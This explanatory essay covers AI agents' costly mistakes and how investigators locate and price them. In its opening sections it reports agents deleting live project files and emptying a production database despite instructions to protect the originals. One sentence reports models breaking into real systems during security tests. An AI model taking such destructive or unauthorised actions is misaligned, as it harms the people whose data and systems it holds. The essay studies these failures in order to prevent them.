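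A developer was building software to analyse historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer's agent had instructions to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of 11 jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old one. But the mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but point elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. Its log lists 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

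The script also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. The developer admitted they had no current copy in a remote repository. Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox that limits which files they can reach, but on Windows the sandbox requires an extra component, WSL2.

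The agent could have searched the mirror for links before deleting it. If there was enough disk space, it could also have renamed the old mirror and built the new one beside it, which would have left the linked folders untouched. The instruction to protect the originals was a reason to take one of these precautions. Without the trajectory, though, we can't tell whether the agent had already seen that the mirror contained junctions. If it had, deleting through them was a much worse decision.

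The ten successful jobs were little reassurance. If each job had a 5% chance of destroying something, all ten would still go well about 60% of the time.

### A live database in the wrong field

Two months earlier, a harmless-sounding command emptied another developer's database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reconstructs the case from the developer's post. The developer was reworking part of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live Supabase database. The agent had permission to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

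The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of a database's structure. This requires a "shadow" database, a disposable one where Prisma can rebuild the structure from scratch. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from out-of-date instructions. The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old instructions didn't include them.

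The agent could have created an empty shadow database or asked the developer for one. Prisma's documentation warned against using the same address for both databases, but the tool itself offered no protection. Prisma explains that a shadow database "gets wiped at the start of every run, with no prompt", so a person who pasted the wrong address would have lost the same data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content but had to spend unplanned time on it.

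In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic began to disclose incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In September 2026, it judged that these models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

### The Swedish television season

An AI agent probably did not wipe a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, though many outlets reported in October 2026 that one had. The story came from the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose unnamed sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, where it deleted the finished edit (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's figure of hundreds of days of lost work but called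 the agent's role disputed.

The broadcaster, TV4, agrees that the edit is gone, but its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denies that AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found that the show had been deleted through human error and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

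A named executive denies the allegation, which comes from unnamed sources, so the case doesn't belong on a list of agents' errors unless better evidence appears. It does show how much harm a failed backup can cause, whether a person or software deletes the data.

### When a one-minute check pays

Suppose a check takes one minute of a person's time, which at $60 an hour costs $1. The check is worth making if

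**p × d × L > c**

where p is the chance that the deletion would destroy something the principal needs, d is the share of such mistakes that the check would catch, L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of the check. The table uses invented losses, a p of 1 in 1,000 and a check that catches every mistake.

| If the deletion turns out to be wrong | Loss | Average loss the check prevents | Chance of a mistake above which the check pays |
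|---|---|---|---|
| Someone restores a backup in half an hour | $30 | $0.03 | 1 in 30 |
| Someone spends eight hours rebuilding the work | $480 | $0.48 | 1 in 480 |
| A small firm loses its records for good | $50,000 | $50 | 1 in 50,000 |

When the loss would be permanent, a $1 check prevents an average loss of $50 per deletion. The benefit is easy to miss in a single deletion because the check finds nothing wrong 999 times in 1,000. Over 1,000 such deletions, the checks would cost $1,000, while an agent that never checked would have a 63% chance of causing at least one permanent loss.

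The top row shows why an agent shouldn't ask about everything. If a backup can restore the data in half an hour, the same check costs $1 and saves three cents. Asking too often can also make the important questions useless, because people begin to approve requests without reading them. If a tired reviewer catches only 1% of mistakes, even the check on permanent deletions prevents an average loss of $0.50, which is less than the check costs. An agent can avoid much of this problem by doing the first checks itself, since looking for links in a folder or reading the documentation takes none of the principal's time.

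An agent therefore needs to know whether it can undo a deletion before it can decide how much checking is worthwhile. Whether it can depends on the whole system more than on the command, as Railway's two routes to the same deletion show. A copy that the agent can't reach also helps. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November 2026 during a job to renumber pages. Baude got the files back because Dropbox, where they were stored, had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

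### Agent or operator?

Many readers blamed Crane for what happened at PocketOS. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), quotes that view. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly attributes the loss to a decision to give an agent access to production. Reddit users also faulted the developer with the 48,218 missing files for not keeping a remote copy before letting an agent work on the project.

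The operators also had a defense. Crane had set explicit safety rules for the project, and says that Cursor's rules also forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. The other developer had told Claude Code to leave the originals alone. Crane had not knowingly given the agent a token for the production database either, although in practice an agent can use any token in a file it can read.

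None of the companies involved is neutral. Railway's chief executive attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, which puts the fault on Crane's side, but he also acknowledged that the API lacked the delay. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

OpenAI's account of a similar fault divides the causes more evenly between the user's setup and the model's mistake. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the user had given the agent full access with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model then tried to make a temporary folder by redefining the setting that names the user's home folder, and deleted the real home folder by mistake.

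An agent and its operator can both make regret-like errors in the same incident, because they have different alternatives. An agent can't narrow its own token or create last week's backup, but its operator can limit the token and keep backups from the start. Suppose the PocketOS outage cost $10,000. The agent would have prevented the whole loss by asking instead of guessing, and so would the operator by limiting the token to web domains. Each therefore has an ex post regret of $10,000, but adding the two would count the same loss twice.

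The operator's share of the responsibility depends on what the operator knew at the time. Crane says Railway gave no warning of how much the token could do. If so, storing it was a smaller error than it looks in hindsight. Relying on backups kept in the same volume is harder to excuse because, by Crane's own account, Railway documented that wiping a volume deletes them.

The companies that supply the tools can reduce the loss without changing the agent. Railway now delays every API deletion by 48 hours. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma 8 has no shadow database or reset command. The same wrong guess would now do less damage on either system, so an evaluator who compares two models by the damage they cause has to give both the same permissions and backups.

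### Why incident counts are unreliable

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by the security company Cyera, advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The report is a useful place to look for cases, but Cyera sells protection against such damage and a longer list helps its sales, so each case needs checking against the statements of the people affected.

Even detailed evidence can lead people to blame an agent for damage it didn't cause. In March 2026 a user reported that Claude Code was wiping unsaved changes every ten minutes. The evidence included more than 95 log entries at exact intervals and a live reproduction. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, called it thorough and repeated the claim as fact. The user then found that the real cause was their own tool, which was running in the background and resetting the folder.

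Errors also remain in the records after someone has corrected them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports the recovery but wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor.

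The AI Incident Database has a more careful record of the July case. The record includes a date, a named editor and the word "alleged" beside the companies involved. It also groups three reports under one incident, so the case isn't counted three times. However, the entry relies on a developer's post, and the evidence is still incomplete.

A trustworthy count would need a fixed definition of an incident and, for each case, the trajectory or system logs showing that the agent issued the command. It would also record the agent's permissions and, after a follow-up, what the owner had recovered. It would separately list cases supported only by one person's account.

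It would also need to include the number of runs the incidents came from. Without that number, 188 cases could mean that agents destroy data far more often than human programmers do, or far less often. All three confirmed or alleged deletions described step by step above involved Claude models, but this doesn't show that Claude is more destructive than other models, because nobody has published how often each model runs with permission to delete things. Users of other models have reported similar deletions. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity says that an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a Supabase database while trying to fix an administrator's access.

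## How do investigators find the costly step and put a price on it?

The command that caused a deletion is usually easy to find, but the mistake behind most failed runs is harder to locate. An agent answering a customer's complaint might send the wrong refund at step 60 because it skipped a page of the refund policy at step 12. An investigator has to find that earlier step and then work out how much better the run would have gone with a different action there. The investigator can calculate the difference in a simulated world with known rules, or measure it if the agent can run again from the same point. Otherwise, someone has to judge it by reading the log.

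### Exact lookahead

Exact lookahead computes the best achievable result after each possible action, which gives a regret for every step. It needs complete rules, including the probability of every chance event. Suppose an agent has to cross a small grid from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down and paying a fee on entering each square. The table gives each square's fee and the lowest possible cost of the rest of the trip.

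| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Start, $7 to go | Fee $1, $9 to go | Fee $9, $1 to go |
| Middle | Fee $2, $5 to go | Fee $8, $1 to go | Fee $1, $0 to go |
| Bottom | Fee $2, $3 to go | Fee $3, $0 to go | Finish, no fee |

The "to go" figures come from working backwards from the finish. From the centre square, the agent can go right for $1 or down for $3, and either way the last move is free, so the lowest cost is $1. From the top centre square, going down costs $8 plus that $1, and going right costs $9 plus $1, so the lowest cost is $9.

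Suppose the agent goes right, down, down and right, and pays $12. The best route, down twice and then right twice, costs $7. The agent's biggest mistake is its opening move, which costs only $1 but has a regret of $3, because it commits the agent to paying at least $1 + $9 = $10 instead of $7. The $8 move would stand out on the receipts, but it has no regret, since the only alternative at that point would have cost $10. Going down from the middle of the grid for $3 instead of right for $1 has a regret of $2. The two regrets add up to the $5 that the agent overpaid.

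When chance affects the result, the solver averages over the possible outcomes. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, scored language models this way in 60 small story worlds. In one of them, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that may not have been loaded into the van. The agent can travel back in time once to load it, but whatever the agent has already read stays true. A photo taken after the van left has a 70% chance of showing the head still on its stand, and if the agent sees that, it can no longer load the head. Looking at the photo therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%. The solver measures ex ante regret, so it scores the look as a loss of 0.7 even in the three runs in ten where the photo turns out to be harmless.

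Measuring the regret from each step also shows where a loss comes from. In the 30 worlds with a trap of this kind, reading records accounted for at least 97% of the regret of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and what the models did afterwards added little.

The method fails when nobody can write out the rules, as is the case for most deployed agents. A solver can't compute, for example, how a supplier will answer a lower offer. Even in a solvable world, the size of the regret depends on what information the investigator assumes was available to the agent. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated coding agent's world with 46 states and some hidden variables. A model's quick choices agreed with the computed best move in only 54% of states, yet its tasks took an average of 32.96 minutes, only 10% longer than the 29.94 minutes for the computed moves. A controller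 that could see the hidden variables needed 18.82 minutes, so by that comparison the same model would appear to waste 14 minutes per task. Most of that isn't regret, because the model had no access to those variables.

### Counterfactual replay

When investigators can't calculate what would have happened, they can sometimes find out by rerunning the agent. They restore the state from just before a step, substitute a different action and let the agent finish. Each continuation is called a rollout. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one changed action leads to a range of outcomes, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) stresses. Investigators therefore need many rollouts to estimate a success rate.

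To restore the state, the SymTrace system in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) replays the recorded replies from the model and its tools until the run reaches the chosen step, then lets the agent act live. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) repeat every recorded action in a simulated office and check that each result matches the original byte for byte.

Replay also needs a control, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try with no help. In one set-up for maths problems, *MASIF* (2026) found that replaying the original step unchanged rescued 42.1% of failed runs, and correcting the step brought no clear further benefit. Canale and Soulis therefore subtract the success rate after the original action from the success rate after the replacement. They tested 13 models on 62 failures from the back office of a simulated online shop, averaging 66 steps each. Each model read the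 whole run and proposed one replacement action. Grok 4.7 achieved the largest gain, 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not fixed by any of the models.

In one of these runs, an agent refunded a customer for late deliveries and then sent an incomplete email. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. With seven of the new emails, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five with the original, so these rewrites gained 80 points. With the other two, four in five succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which gained 60 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26. None of its five continuations succeeded, while three of five did with the original refund, so the change lost 60 points. The shop's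 automatic checker had flagged only the email, so the original refund was presumably right.

Five continuations are too few to estimate how much a single step lowered the chance of success. If the true success rate is one half with either action, the measured difference between them will typically be off by about 30 percentage points. Cutting that error to 5 points takes 200 continuations for each action. Canale and Soulis can use five because they average over 62 failures.

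*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses rollouts to estimate the chance of success throughout runs in which agents edit the code of Django, a web framework. One agent began with an estimated 88% chance and did not lose the task until its last step, step 76. During that run, the estimate rose from 4 successes in 8 rollouts to 27 in 32, though this could be noise. Another run began with a chance of only 6%, so no later step could lower it much. Both runs have a decisive step, but correcting the one at step 76 was probably worth far more.

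To turn these probabilities into money, an investigator can multiply the gain by the value of success. If a correctly handled complaint saves the shop $200, a gain of 60 percentage points is worth $120. This only works when all failures cost about the same. The checker in the simulated shop fails a refund whether it is wrong by one cent or by €100. When the cost of failures varies this much, it is better to record the money lost in each continuation and compare the averages.

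Replay also takes a lot of computation. The number of rollouts is the number of steps times the number of alternatives times the number of repeats. With 66 steps, three alternatives and five repeats, that is 990 rollouts, plus 330 for the control. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) trained a small model to predict which steps are worth replaying. On kinds of run the model had not seen in training, its five suggestions recovered 93% of the top steps that full replay would have found, without any new rollouts. Full replay here meant removing or disturbing one event at a time under fixed rules, which is simpler than letting a live agent finish.

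The biggest limit is that investigators can't reset the outside world. They can restore a database, but a supplier will still remember an offer. Anthropic got around this in Project Deal by running the whole market several times with agents on both sides. For a deal with a real person, the investigator has to simulate the other side, so the estimate of the loss from the step is only as accurate as the simulation.

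### The best repair depends on who carries on

The grid calculation assumes that the agent plays perfectly after the corrected move. Suppose an investigator changes the opening move from right to down, which saves $3 under that assumption. If the agent then turns right into the $8 square and goes down from there, it pays $13, which is $1 more than it paid originally.

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured how much this matters for real models. They define the net gain of a repair as

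**R = p(h, a′) − p(h, a)**

where h is the history up to the step, a is the original action, a′ is the replacement, and p is the probability that the run succeeds when the same agent finishes it. They took failed runs of small agents and fixed a list of possible repairs for each run, at several steps. Then they let different evaluators choose one repair from the list. An evaluator's loss is the net gain of the repair chosen using the agent's own rollouts minus the net gain of the repair the evaluator chose. Separate rollouts of the agent, which had played no part in either choice, supplied both figures.

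Most of the results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks. Greedy replay means rerunning the agent so that it always picks its most probable next word. The screened set contains only failures where earlier rollouts showed that some repair helped, so its losses aren't directly comparable with the others.

| How the evaluator chose the repair | Failures | Loss in success probability |
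|---|---|---|
| Rollouts of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B | Unscreened | 0.25 |
| Greedy replay of the agent itself (7B and Llama-3.1-8B) | Unscreened | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Rollouts of the same agent after further training | Unscreened | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| A reasoning model reading the log | Screened | 0.53 |
| The same reader, told what closed containers held | Screened | 0.19 |

A loss of 0.25 means the 7B agent would complete about 25 fewer tasks in every hundred than if its own rollouts had guided the choice. On these failures, its own rollouts beat a random choice by 0.71, so relying on the stronger model lost roughly a third of that gain.

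The stronger model sometimes needs no help at the step where the weaker one is stuck. In one failed run, the 7B agent's best repair was going to the fridge at step 0. The 14B model already succeeded from step 0 without that repair, so the repair appeared to have no value for it, and it gained most from going to the fridge at step 20. This explains only part of the loss, which was still 0.17 in the 41 of 60 runs where the 14B model also failed more often than not at the 7B agent's best step. Liao and Liang also ran fresh rollouts on 37 runs where the best repair had differed between the two models. On average, the 7B agent did better with its own repair than with the 14B model's by 0.33, and the 14B model did better with its own by 0.18.

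Running more rollouts doesn't make up for using a different model from the agent's. Repairs chosen with 20 rollouts of the 14B model gave the 7B agent a gain of 0.63, the same as repairs chosen with a single rollout of the agent itself. With five rollouts of the agent, the gain was 0.82. Greedy replay uses the agent's own model but still goes wrong, partly because an agent that always picks its most probable word tends to repeat its mistakes.

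The log-reading judge did much better in a small grid world, where it lost only 0.06. In ALFWorld, the log doesn't show what is inside closed containers. Once Liao and Liang gave the judge this information, it found the right action but picked the best step in only 47% of runs. The 14B model and Llama had the same difficulty. They mostly agreed with the 7B agent about the best action at any given step, and their errors were in choosing which step to correct.

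The losses were smaller elsewhere. In WebShop, a simulated online store, using the 14B model's choices lowered the 7B agent's reward by 0.07, which was still nearly half of the gain from choosing well. On τ²-bench, a customer service test, using a substitute model lowered reward by only 0.03, but even the agent's own rollouts beat a random choice by just 0.10.

All the repaired agents were small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The agents that run shops and edit databases are much larger, and Liao and Liang did not test any of that size. A strong agent may recover from almost any step of an easy task, so the choice of step would matter little. On a hard task, it could matter as much as it did for the 7B agent.

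An investigator fixing a deployed agent should therefore test repairs with the current version of that agent. Three of the agent's own rollouts per candidate repair were nearly as good as five. To measure how far a decision fell short of the best possible one, the investigator should still assume perfect play afterwards. Otherwise a bad decision could seem acceptable because the agent would have mishandled the alternative too.

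### A model reads the log

Most investigators have no solver and cannot restore the environment to an earlier state, so they give the log to a language model and ask where the run went wrong. The output is a step number and a reason, without an estimate of how much that step worsened the outcome.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this task its usual form. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to follow correctly, would turn failure into success. If a run contains several such mistakes, the earliest counts:

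**t\* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0**

Here τ is the run, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures by teams of agents. For each failure, human experts labelled the decisive step and the agent responsible. In 2025, with GPT-4o as the judge, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for picking steps at random.

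Newer models do much better. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45 to 50% on Who&When failures, which are short runs with about nine candidate steps each.

Two methods from late 2026 look for the faulty step without using a large model as a judge. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, SOAP, which learns from failed runs with no labels marking the faulty step. SOAP passes each step through a small open model and compares the model's internal representations of the steps. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so patterns that recur across many runs mostly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a set of these patterns and gives a high error score to any step that fits them poorly.

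The step with the highest score may still be a symptom. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover, and the failed recovery attempts look worse than the click. SOAP therefore passes part of each later step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on:

**final score = own score + γ × weighted average of the later steps' scores**

The weights come from the model's attention, which determines how much each piece of text draws on earlier ones. The setting γ is a number between 0 and 1. SOAP does use some labels, since Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose γ and other settings using a labelled fifth of the runs.

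Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, do use labels for training. Their program counts words and short strings of characters in each step and learns, by comparing pairs of steps from the same run, which kind tends to be the decisive one. It then classifies the error from that step's text and details such as which agent took the step, without using the text of the other steps. (AgentRx, a framework for diagnosing failed runs, has also tried locating the step before classifying it.)

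| Method | Failed runs | Right step named |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, SOAP | Who&When, automatically built teams | 47.6% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, SOAP | Who&When, hand-built team | 34.5% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, SOAP | TraceElephant, two sets | 35.7% and 23.2% |
| Duan and colleagues, RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, planted errors | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues, RecordRoute | Who&When failures in CatchBench | 37.5% |
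| Duan and colleagues, RecordRoute | TraceElephant | 27.1% |

The SOAP figures use Qwen3.5-9B as the small model. The rows don't form a ranking because their test runs and training differ. The hand-built set leaves only 29 runs for testing, so one run moves the score by more than three points.

RecordRoute's 90.9% accuracy is for errors that researchers planted in successful runs. On natural failures, its accuracy falls to 27% and 37%. Planted errors may leave traces in the wording, since the program still found 87% of them after Duan and colleagues masked the content words. It also did worse on agent frameworks left out of its training, where it found 49% of the planted errors, no better than always naming the last step. For natural failures, it is more useful for narrowing the search, because its top three suggestions included the labelled step in 78% of the CatchBench runs.

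According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the always-last rule is right for 88% of one model's airline failures and 96% of its retail failures on τ-bench, because nearly all the labelled steps come at the end. On Who&When, however, the labelled step falls near the middle of the run or earlier. A judge's accuracy therefore means little without the score of such a rule on the same runs.

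A model can also name the accepted step without knowing how to fix it. For each failure, Canale and Soulis compared each model's choice of step with the one the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra matched that choice in 87% of cases, more than any other model, but came eighth when they scored the repairs by replay. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the last step of every run, its gain fell from 45.2 points to 28.1.

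A judge may also miss an error that leaves the final reply looking normal. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted errors in correct customer support runs and scored a judge by how much more often it flagged the damaged runs than the clean originals. For errors that didn't change the reply, the difference was 69 percentage points when the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply. It reached 100 points when Mohammadi told the same model to check each step. An investigator looking for costly decisions should therefore ask the judge to assess the decisions themselves, not only the result.

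### What human labels can settle

The three Who&When experts spent 84 hours producing the human labels behind these scores, or about 27 minutes per failure. They sometimes had to visit the web pages an agent had visited to check whether the information was there. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels. They discussed these cases until everyone agreed, so each failure has one official answer even where experts had doubts.

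They also had to imagine the corrected run, because nobody ran it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier step should run the alternative. Replay also produces errors, as the five-rollout comparisons show, but it would at least reveal when correcting a supposedly decisive step changes nothing.

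Experts can also disagree because they are looking for different kinds of step. Suppose an agent skips a page of the refund policy at step 12, calculates the wrong amount at step 30 and sends the money at step 58. The labelling rules in *SearchAuditor* (2026) call for the step that set the wrong path, even if the agent could still have recovered, so an expert following them would choose step 12. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the origin, the earliest departure that led to the failure, even though this may come before the decisive step. Someone looking for the point of no return would choose step 58. Step 12 is the useful answer for improving how the agent reads policies, and step 58 is the useful one for deciding where to require a person's approval.

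These labels can mark skipping the page as decisive, but none of them shows whether reading it would have raised the chance of a correct refund by 5 percentage points or by 80.

### Judges who know the ending

A judge who knows that a run failed may blame a reasonable step. The agent that waited for the $100 part to get cheaper ended up paying $150, but waiting was the better choice given the information the agent had. A judge who has to name the mistake in this "failed" run will still name the wait, since nothing else in the run could have changed the result. The counterfactual half of the Who&When definition doesn't prevent this, because buying immediately would have turned failure into success. Whether the wait counts as the error therefore depends only on whether the judge already considers it a mistake.

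Replay has the same weakness if the investigator restores the outcome too. If every rollout keeps the price rise, buying is $50 better than waiting, but if each rollout draws a new price from the forecast the agent had, waiting is $6 better on average. Investigators who want to measure ex ante regret therefore have to redraw whatever the agent couldn't have known.

Some evidence suggests that language models are prone to hindsight bias. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 replication by Almeida and colleagues of a study on legal responsibility, in which knowing the outcome affected language models much more than it affected people. A direct test on agent logs, rather than legal cases, would give judges runs that are identical except for their endings.

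Canale and Soulis come closest to such a test. They had models supervise runs in progress as well as diagnose finished ones. A supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points as a diagnoser and 30.6 as a supervisor. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later named as the mistake. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two roles.

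So hindsight made the right repair easier to find for one model out of four. But the experiment doesn't show that hindsight made Sol blame reasonable steps. The diagnosers saw both the later steps and the failure, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Every run they saw also really had failed.

Other experiments show that irrelevant hints can sway a judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to the database confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows correctly, but still marked the run as a failure after reading a false note that an expert had found a problem. The same judge passed the run when it was not shown the note. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied judges that saw an earlier score. In the case it tested, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence.

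This makes it safer to withhold the outcome from the judge than to tell the judge to ignore it. *Counsel* (2026) gives the judge only what the agent had at that step and what the agent then did, without any later steps or the judge's own earlier verdicts. Canale and Soulis also included 25 successful runs among the failures. Their supervisors interfered with between one and eight of these, which gives a false-alarm rate that failures alone can't provide.

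It may also help to let the judge say that nothing was wrong. Nakayashiki's instruction to assess the decision by what was known beforehand only partly stopped models from drawing bad lessons from chance failures. A different instruction did better. It used the same wording for successes and failures and allowed the answer that nothing needed to change, and it cut the share of sessions that went on to name the worse tool from 11.6% to 3.1%. Because it differed from the original in two ways, it isn't clear which change helped.

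Hiding the result can make the judge less accurate at finding the step that led to the loss. When Zhang and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to the task, its accuracy in finding the step rose from 15.3% to 25.5% with one method on automatically built teams. Investigators can get the benefits of both hiding and showing the result by working in two passes. The judge first rates each decision without seeing what came later, then receives the outcome and looks for the step that led to the loss. If the judge rates a step as sound in the first pass but picks it out in the second, the decision may have been unlucky.

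### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent why it did something takes almost no effort, and owners often do it first after an accident. The answer usually sounds plausible, but it is the weakest of the five kinds of evidence and can be plainly wrong, as it was with the 72 eggs.

In Zhang's time-travel worlds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the trap record in 41% of runs when reading it was harmless and in 56% when it could ruin the plan. In its replies, the model mostly presents the record as a way to find out which change it needs. That may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the model read the record more often when doing so was dangerous. Zhang also found that where a model read the trap first in some runs but not in others, it had usually written less before the bad choice. This is only a possible clue to the cause, because Zhang didn't control how much the models wrote.

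The text an agent writes before it sees the result is more useful. After a trap had blocked the change it needed, Sonnet tried the change anyway about two fifths of the time, and in nearly all of those replies it wrote that the change would fail. So Sonnet had understood the rule, and wording the rule more clearly may not help. GPT-4o-mini tried the blocked change in three quarters of such cases and rarely wrote that it would fail, which is consistent with misunderstanding the rule.

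Even an explanation the agent writes afterwards can suggest something to test. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. With a copy of the system, an investigator could restore the run to just before the deletion, add a note that the volume holds live customer records, and count how often the agent still deletes the volume. If the note makes no difference, the guess did not cause the deletion.

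## Do agents learn to stop repeating a losing choice?

One bad purchase may be bad luck, but an agent that uses the same poor supplier every week has had a chance to learn. Claudius, for example, was offering discounts again within days of announcing their end. To measure learning, researchers add up an agent's losses over many rounds and subtract the total for the best single option, held from start to finish. Over T rounds, the cumulative regret is

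**R(T) = [ℓ₁(a₁) + … + ℓ_T(a_T)] − min over a of [ℓ₁(a) + … + ℓ_T(a)]**

where ℓₜ(a) is the loss from option a in round t, and aₜ is the option the agent chose in that round.

Suppose an agent assigns each task to one of two helpers. Helper A succeeds 60% of the time and helper B 50%. An agent that always chooses B can expect 50 successes in 100 tasks instead of 60, a cumulative regret of 10. An agent that keeps alternating between A and B can expect to lose 5 successes every 100 tasks.

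An agent has "no regret" if its average regret per round, R(T)/T, goes to zero as the rounds continue, whatever the losses are. Its total regret may still grow. If the total is 5 after 100 rounds and 10 after 400, the average has halved from 0.05 to 0.025. The average for the agent stuck with B stays at 0.1.

An agent that always chooses the helper with the better record so far can get stuck on the worse one. If it tries each helper once, A fails and B succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In that case, A's recorded success rate is 0%, and B's can never fall that low, so the agent never tries A again. Averaged over all runs, this rule loses at least 0.02 per round, however long it continues.

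A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, which gives a bonus to options with few tries:

**score = success rate so far + c × √(ln t / n)**

Here t is the round, n is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and c sets the size of the bonus. Suppose c is 1 and, by round 10, A has failed its only task and B has succeeded at five of nine. A scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52 and B scores 0.56 + 0.51 = 1.06 (after rounding), so the agent tries A again. The bonuses shrink as the agent tries each helper more, and it gradually settles on the better one.

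*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on this 60/50 problem. Each model had 30 runs of 50 rounds, and before every choice it saw how often it had used each helper and how often that helper had succeeded. UCB mostly used A and occasionally checked B. The language models tended to give nearly all the tasks to one helper, and in many runs that helper was B.

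A run that settles on A after two or three results has almost no regret if A is the better helper, but the agent relied on as little evidence as in the runs that settled on B. An evaluator therefore needs many runs to find this fault. Sticking with one helper is also harmless when both are equally good. But Qwen often gave almost every task to A even when A succeeded 10% of the time and B 50%, which means about 20 fewer successes over 50 rounds than giving them all to B.

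In a further test, where the two helpers had success rates of 60% and 40%, Qwen came to favour the worse helper in 50% of runs. Putting the UCB formula in the prompt cut this to 23.3%, and giving Qwen the calculated scores cut it to zero. So Qwen could use the scores but could not reliably calculate them. Choi and colleagues did not repeat this test with the larger models.

### How earlier models got stuck

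Researchers call these problems bandits, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose among five buttons, one that gave a reward 60% of the time and four that gave one 40% of the time. They varied the wording of the prompt, how it presented past results and the form of the answer, and only one combination of model and prompt worked reliably.

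When agents failed, they usually stopped pressing the best button early in the run and never returned to it. With the plainest prompt, this happened in more than 60% of GPT-4's 20 runs, each of which lasted 500 rounds. More rounds can't fix this, because an agent that never presses the best button gets no new evidence about it.

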